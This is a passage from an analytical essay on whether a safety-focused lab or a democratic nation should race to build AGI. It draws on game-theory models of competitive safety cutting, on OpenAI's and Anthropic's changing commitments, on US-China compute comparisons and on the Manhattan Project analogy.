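p(r0 − r1) + (1 − p)k > d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rivals carry a risk of 20% and the careful lab 10%, and that the careful lab has a one-in-four chance of arriving first. If no rival copies it (k = 0), its carefulness lowers the overall risk by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points, so its entry does harm if the extra speed adds more than that. If its example lowers the rivals' risk by 2 points, that threshold rises to 2.5 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points.

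Halving the danger if the careful lab builds AGI first lowers the overall risk by only 2.5 percentage points, because another lab will probably get there first. If the lab is only slightly more careful than the others, with a danger of 18%, its chance of arriving first lowers the risk by half a point, and three-quarters of its benefit comes from the example it sets. The founders can't simply raise p, because a lab improves its odds by moving faster, which raises d.

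### Why competitors cut precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

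A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it wins one time in n, and whenever it does, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain and the loss are equal:

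s = μ/(e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, they take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves their safety.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. It sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level it can choose without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut precautions to overtake it. A team with a lead of e or more can be completely safe and still win. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when μ = 2, meaning that teams differ in capability by up to twice as much as they could gain by dropping all precautions.

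| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Information is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

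All the teams in this model want the same things, and they differ in safety only because they differ in what they know and where they stand in the race. A founder could fairly object that people differ in how much they value safety, but the model still shows the pressure that a founder's good character would have to withstand. It also gives some support to the plan of arriving first, because a team with a long lead takes full precautions. But a newcomer just behind the leader takes away the lead that made those precautions possible.

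Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and reducing enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) worked out one way to reduce enmity, in which every competitor pledges part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. If competitors pledge half and value a donated dollar at 60% of one they keep, effective enmity falls by three-eighths. A leader with a given lead then takes 1.6 times the precautions, up to the maximum. A careful newcomer that persuaded every competitor to sign would therefore make the race safer even if it never won.

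### What a near finish line changes

That race has a single round, so it can't show how the date of AGI affects behavior. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Developers earn a small benefit in each round, and the winner gets a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well.

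Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the ordinary benefit is 4 a step. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a step, so speed matters most. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, and developers do better by collecting the ordinary benefits safely. As a result, unsafe developers took over in most of the short races, and safe developers took over in the long ones.

In short races, the outcome also depends on how likely a setback is. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off with safe development once the probability of a setback passes 33%. But developers don't adopt safe habits on their own until it passes 78%. Between those figures, they all develop unsafely and end up worse off. Developers respond to how far away they think the prize is, so the belief that AGI is near, which persuades a careful founder to enter, also gives every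 other lab a reason to be less careful. It would have the same effect even if it were mistaken.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of firms. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative for them. Dziuda explained in a summary published by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is a formal version of the founders' argument that "someone will build it anyway", and each firm that joins the race for this reason brings the industry closer to that critical number.

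### How much one lab's restraint is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the last stretch of AI development, a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month and makes all later stages less dangerous. A slower lab reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer there.

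A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and each lab's chance of winning it is proportional to e^(−κT), where T is the number of months the lab takes to arrive and κ measures how much arriving early helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which gives a lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrived together.

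A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if the month cuts the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rates of danger added up, by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The term N·r is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The other term is what a lab can take from its rivals by arriving sooner. With three labs, r at 0.25% and π at one half, the two terms add up to about 8.3% a month. If one rule slowed all the labs equally, delay would not change any lab's chance of winning the prize, and they would accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by only 0.25%.

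| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

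The catastrophe probabilities follow from the model's assumptions and are not findings about the world. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that labs race this hard. Its result is the contrast between racing and following a common rule. If the starting assumption is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%.

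These inputs also affect how much of the racing comes from the contest for the prize. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the 75% version and 44% in the 25% version, averaged over the two ways of doing the calculation. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it imposes on the others.

Going from two labs to three shortens the takeoff by almost ten months and raises the risk from 53% to 75%. This assumes the third lab races like the other two, but a careful one might hold back. Gan tested this by making one of the three labs almost stop its capability research. The other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk fell to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. That is still slightly worse than the 53% risk with two racing labs and no third. The comparison is rough because the model gives each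 lab a smaller share of the danger as labs are added, which itself makes them race harder. The restrained lab in the model also can't help its rivals, for example by publishing safety research.

The model can be used to estimate how much risk a shorter timetable adds. In the 25% version, which is closest to the rivals' 20% in the entry calculation, finishing a month sooner adds about 1.3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If a careful lab's advantage is worth 2.5 points, shortening the takeoff by two months would cancel it. If rivals also copied the lab's practices and the advantage were worth 4 points, it would take three months. These estimates apply to the final stretch, and a month that OpenAI took off the timetable in 2016 may have added far less risk.

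Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. OpenAI originally planned to give its technology away, but its founders intended to share less as AGI came closer because they worried about who else would use the science. Gan's result and the founders' worry could both be right, since the model leaves out foreign rivals and anyone else outside the group of labs.

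### When rivals respond to a slowdown

A careful lab that slows down does much more good if its rivals then slow down too. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, rivals do slow down if the lab's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, when one of N labs holds back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each surviving lab keeps anyway, and otherwise they speed up. The threshold is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so a small act of restraint by one lab is more likely to make the others speed up when there are more labs.

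Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on a measure of the danger they call the effective hazard:

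- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to the speed of safety research, and racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone
- between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, at 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research while its rival catches up. In this case, slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival then slows down too. If it does, both firms stay safe permanently and are better off than if they had raced. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout.

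Faster safety research widens the range of conditions in which pacing can last. This favors a careful lab, provided the lab publishes what it learns and its rivals use it. The entry calculation includes this benefit in k.

Secrecy narrows that range. If a firm can hide its new models for a time L before deploying them, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone reacts, so pacing survives in the middle range only if L is short enough. This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, because their teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. Knowing that a rival is close then tempts a team to gamble. If teams can see a rival speed up and respond, the rival is deterred from trying. The model with responses is more realistic for labs that have been watching one another for ten years.

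Whether labs keep racing also depends on how much they trust each other to stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that but doubted anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that can each stop permanently, where neither is sure the other ever would. If both think the other will probably never stop, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting more quickly that a firm has stopped doesn't always help, because at moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

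OpenAI was founded out of distrust of an existing lab, and so was Anthropic, by Musk's account. A lab founded this way starts out in the conditions under which these firms race to disaster. It can still earn trust later, for example by letting outsiders see its unreleased models.

### What people do in a simulated race

These models assume that players calculate their moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people recruited online into a similar race. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when it would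 end.

Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 units. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out their earnings. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum, and a player who had done so half the time faced half of it.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it didn't. They added the 10% group to the design later.

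They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Falling behind also predicted unsafe choices when both players had just been safe, with each step further behind raising the odds by about a third. But this result is barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounts for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that doesn't. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, being further behind predicted fewer unsafe choices. The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence that people match their rivals is stronger.

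These findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. Every player had a rival, so the study can't show that competition itself made people reckless. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, players matched their rivals' caution as well as their risk-taking. They were more likely to switch to safe development when their rival had just chosen it, which is the response a careful lab hopes for.

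### What the labs promised

Outsiders cannot easily check a founder's claim to be more careful than the competition. When Anthropic published its views on safety in 2023, Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objected that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He quoted a critic at Lightcone, a Berkeley organization concerned with AI risk, who thought the plan amounted to "we are the good guys". Without trust in the company's leaders, the critic wrote, Anthropic was only "adding another player to an AI arms race". In the entry calculation, this is the case where r1 equals r0. The lab's own carefulness then does not reduce the risk, so its entry makes the outcome safer only if the benefit of its example outweighs the harm from all the speed it adds.

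Anthropic has responded by pointing to its conduct, including revenue and commercial leads it gave up. Promises made in advance are better evidence, because they still bind a lab once keeping them hurts its business.

OpenAI made an unusually strong commitment in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this kind of merger, and under the Charter it would happen when it would do the most good.

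In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise in its Charter, as Euronews (2026) noticed. The Charter was still on the company's website in August, so OpenAI had not openly withdrawn it. But in June OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles were the ones guiding its work, and on November 30 Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that "competition drives progress".

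OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival faded just as its conditions were close to being met. In mid-2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was probably a year or two away, and Musk called Anthropic the leader. If OpenAI had agreed with both of them and judged Anthropic to be careful, the promise would have required it to help Anthropic. But only OpenAI could decide whether the conditions were met, and two companies will never agree on that if each thinks it is the more careful one.

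According to Euronews, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and concluded that the technology should be shared widely so that nobody holds the ring. This is a serious argument for having several labs rather than merging them, but it applied equally in 2018, when OpenAI made the promise.

Anthropic's main promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability, and Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if those safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment to stop even if competitors continued. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk.

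Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Gan's figures lend this some support, since one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But that is still a benefit, and Anthropic had known in 2023 that its rivals might not stop. The change also makes it harder to estimate r1 from outside, because the company had promised to stop at a defined point and now relies largely on its own judgment. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but nobody outside the company could tell whether it should have changed its mind.

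### Whether rivals copied Anthropic, and whether it sped them up

Anthropic's 2023 policy is also the best evidence that a careful lab can influence others. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would write such frameworks. Anthropic's example was probably one cause, but governments had also been asking for safety policies since before the British summit of November 2023.

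In the fall of 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This order fits Amodei's account of how good practices spread, but the White House had called for similar steps in between, as he mentions himself. If the practice lasts, it may have value beyond the audits themselves, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, showing rivals what a lab has built internally shortens the time in which anyone could race in secret.

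Labs can copy each other's lapses too. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also cited what its competitors might do when it gave up its promise to stop even if other labs did not. So k can be negative, and a careful lab that loosens its rules may do more harm than a lab that never had a reputation for care.

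The evidence that new labs sped up the others is at least as good. Competition from OpenAI drove up researchers' pay from the day it launched, and Musk now says founding it accelerated AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI labs.

Anthropic tried to avoid this effect by not releasing its first Claude model in 2022. Yet Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic helped set off the industry's acceleration after ChatGPT, even though it had not released its own chatbot. Amodei admits to mistakes in handling this problem but stands by the strategy.

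Nobody has measured how many months closer any of this brought AGI. Google already had chatbots in 2022 and might have released one within a year or so, in which case Anthropic and OpenAI changed the date only a little. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. By 2026, a lab founded for safety was helping to set the pace during a period when, on Gan's assumptions, bringing AGI forward by two or three months is enough to cancel its advantage.

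### Releases that labs held back

A lab can show that it will give something up for caution by not releasing a finished model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

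OpenAI's decision to hold back is good evidence that a lab will act on its safety tests under heavy competition. It also complicates the case for a careful newcomer, because OpenAI is the lab that Anthropic's founders left. Either Anthropic's example had improved OpenAI's behavior, or the difference between r0 and r1 was smaller than the founders thought. OpenAI also lost little by holding back, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

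Keeping a model from customers protects them from it, but the lab can still use it to write code and run experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore hold back releases while continuing to accelerate. Each unreleased model also lengthens the gap between what a lab has and what its rivals can see, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. Holding back a release slows the race only if the lab also slows the research behind it, or at least lets its rivals know how far that research has gone.

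## The same argument applied to nations

In 2015 Sam Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. A decade later, he and Dario Amodei were both arguing that democracies should build it before authoritarian states such as China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. Google, as a company in a democracy, was now on the favored side, but the reasoning was nearly the same: AGI is coming soon, whoever leads will shape the result, and the speaker's side would handle it better than whoever would otherwise lead.

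For labs, "better" meant more careful, and so less likely to cause accidents, mainly an AI that its developers can't control. For nations, it means democratic, because a democratic government is less likely to abuse AGI by dominating other countries or its own citizens. But if nobody controls an AI, it doesn't matter which country built it. A democratic country's lead reduces that danger only if the country uses some of that lead to work on safety.

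### The case for beating China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could advance military technology by decades in a few years. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

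Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. A dictator with superintelligence could also use robot police that never disobey, which would prevent the kinds of coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships.

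He treated the danger of losing control of AI as another reason to race. He argued that a country two months ahead would have no time to stop and check anything, while one two years ahead could give up part of its lead, for example by delaying six months at the most dangerous point. He dismissed an early treaty as fanciful because either side could break it too easily. Instead, once American victory was certain, the US would promise China noninterference and a share of the benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and proliferation. The idea that a long lead leaves room for caution agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The proposed bargain is less convincing, since nobody could enforce a promise made by a country able to disarm all the others.

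Amodei's version is milder. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that democracies could turn superior AI into a durable advantage, perhaps an "eternal 1991" in which they keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that whoever dominates AI will have "military and economic dominance everywhere". His top policy priority is keeping advanced chips out of China. He accepts that the cost of a given level of AI falls about fourfold a year, but at any moment more chips still produce a better model. When the US moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

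A country that races avoids slowing itself down and tries to slow its rivals. Chip controls serve only the second aim. They lengthen a lead without making anyone at home hurry, so a person can support them and still want American labs to go more slowly.

The US government has also begun to describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. But the plan's main reason for racing is that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. That reason would apply to many technologies and doesn't depend on AGI being near or even possible. Support for the plan is therefore weak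 evidence that officials accept the labs' argument.

### Four assumptions and four payoff tables

Like the plan to arrive first, the argument depends on a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term, describes this as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing, and a near date for AGI matters to those assumptions in different ways.

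| Assumption | How it depends on a near date |
|---|---|
| Building AGI soon is technically feasible | This is the near date itself |
| A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage | Not directly; it depends on how fast AI improves after AGI, whenever that is |
| A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage | Very little, though nobody knows who will govern China or the US in fifty years |
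| Another country is racing, or probably will | Partly; a rival that thinks AGI is near has more reason to race |

The two philosophers first grant all four, then present the dispute as a game between two countries that each choose whether to race. They score each outcome by how good it is for "you" and revise the scores three times as their argument proceeds.

| Version | Neither races | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
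|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation is also worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first version of the argument is a prisoner's dilemma between two nations. A nation that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each nation therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

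Cutting the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 doesn't change this. A country that races still gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Making the race more dangerous makes the likely outcome worse, but it gives neither country a reason to drop out alone. Even if winning is worth only 3, racing is as good as holding back when the rival holds back, and better when the rival races. Holding back becomes the better choice only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5, and then only if the rival also holds back. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what the other does.

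So the case against racing needs a further claim, that your conduct changes your rival's. Suppose your rival holds back with probability q if you hold back, and with probability r if you race. With the numbers in the second row, holding back is worth 3q and racing is worth 4r + (1 − r), so you should hold back if

q − r > 1/3

If your choice has no effect on your rival, q equals r and you should always race. If your racing makes the rival certain to race, r is zero, and you should hold back when the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in three. With the original payoff of 2 for mutual racing, that chance would have to exceed two in three. The extra danger therefore matters a good deal once your restraint can influence the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the one-in-three threshold is not an estimate.

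They think racing does influence rivals, because it persuades them that they must race to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In that case, most of the danger would exist anyway, and joining in might add little to it.

They also leave out the possibility that a catastrophe would be worse than losing. If mutual racing were worth less than 0, a country facing a determined rival would do better to let it win. Whether catastrophe would be worse than losing may be the deepest disagreement in the debate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, much as some people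 in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

### Whether a lead would be decisive

In most technologies, a country that falls behind can catch up later. People fear losing the AGI race to China much more because the winner might gain a decisive advantage that is permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that anyone would gain such an advantage.

AI may improve in many small steps, none of which gives the leading country control over a rival one step behind. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead to have that control, and such a lead is hard to build. Pushing the frontier forward costs more than following, partly because a follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models. The follower can also steal the leader's models. AI companies are at about level two or three on a common five-level scale of security, where the top level means protection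 against a determined attack by a major state. A country that expected permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. And military strength still depends heavily on how many drones and other weapons a country can build, and that number may not rise as fast as the intelligence of its software.

The best reply relies on recursive self-improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the view that once AI does most AI research, progress compounds and any gap keeps growing. If research runs ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old rate, even though the follower is still only six months behind.

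This is a serious answer to the claim that AI improves in small steps, because the leader might take many steps before its rival takes one. The argument is weaker for weapons. The Gulf War coalition had spent years building its equipment and training people to use it, whereas a country six months ahead in AI would have mostly designs. Aschenbrenner's best example is therefore hacking, which needs no factories. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

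Fast self-improvement also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, and then no country has the advantage. The speed that would make a short lead decisive also leaves no time for safety work. A country could gain a decisive advantage, but it would need rapid self-improvement, good security, a quick way to turn software into power, and luck with alignment. A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't show that a country would have any of these.

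### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a study of the rhetoric of the AI race, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its spending showed that it was racing to AGI. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They added that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

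Chinese policy documents mostly fit this reading. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, an ambitious goal but an industrial one. The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The plan seems aimed more at putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices than at reaching AGI first.

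Public documents can't rule out a secret program, and some Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek has said so since its founding, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that openly aim for superintelligence. The evidence shows a government promoting AI and several companies trying to build AGI, which is roughly the situation in the US before its officials began to talk about a race.

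Aschenbrenner might accept nearly all of this. In 2024 he was forecasting what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognized the importance of AGI. He expected them to do so as AI began to automate software engineering and AI revenue grew rapidly. Both have since happened, but no visible national race to AGI has followed. This is only moderate evidence against his forecast, because governments can be slow and the most dramatic results came in the second half of 2026.

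Publishing Aschenbrenner's forecast could help make it true. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his account "performative" for this reason. If American officials act because they expect China to race, Chinese officials have more reason to start racing. Amodei himself conceded that chip controls may stimulate China's chip industry.

### How close China is

China is short of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study the site, which is in Inner Mongolia and is among the largest AI data centers in China. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. On its *Huawei Horinger* page, Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have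 the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still only about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

The shortage extends well beyond one site. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's main limit today is fast memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but expects its advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period.

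Aschenbrenner expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest data centers, and thought China could outbuild the US. He was right that China builds power plants quickly. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes giant floating wind turbines 70 kilometers off China's southern coast. So far, however, China's abundant power has not made up for its shortage of chips.

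Chinese companies also use computing power outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that they can rent the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign clouds in 2026, twelve times what Horinger has, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the US allowed three million H200s to be exported to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

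American and Chinese AI models are much closer to each other than the two countries' chip industries are. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) puts the American lead in models at three to six months. He says that Chinese companies stayed close by using smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that in November 2026 Washington and the labs moved to block all three. He thinks the lead could grow to nine months. This is one commentator's estimate, but it fits the argument that following is cheaper than leading.

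On these figures, the US doesn't have the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for safety. A six-month delay would use up most of a nine-month lead and all of a shorter one. But it's hard to see how China could turn a brief lead into lasting dominance, since its chip shortage would leave it with far less computing power to run automated researchers. If AGI arrives before 2030, as the labs expect, it will arrive during that shortage. A near date therefore makes the race feel urgent, but it also makes China a weaker rival than it would be in twenty years, by which time Amodei thinks its chips may have caught up.

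### The race against a German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which the commission took as its model, also began as a race. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom. Germany had some of the best physicists, and in 1939 it stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of this in a letter that August. The following year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. They saw no defense against such a bomb except the threat to retaliate with another.

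Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, had come to the same conclusion. He hated the idea of building such a weapon, but thought that if Hitler might get one, Britain needed one to deter him. That was a reasonable belief given what anyone knew in 1939. Early in 1944 Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb.

In the first half of 1942, German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept only a modest research program. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that August, so nearly all the Allied effort came after Germany had dropped out of the race. The Allies didn't know this until November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

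When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. As far as historians know, no other scientist there resigned for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

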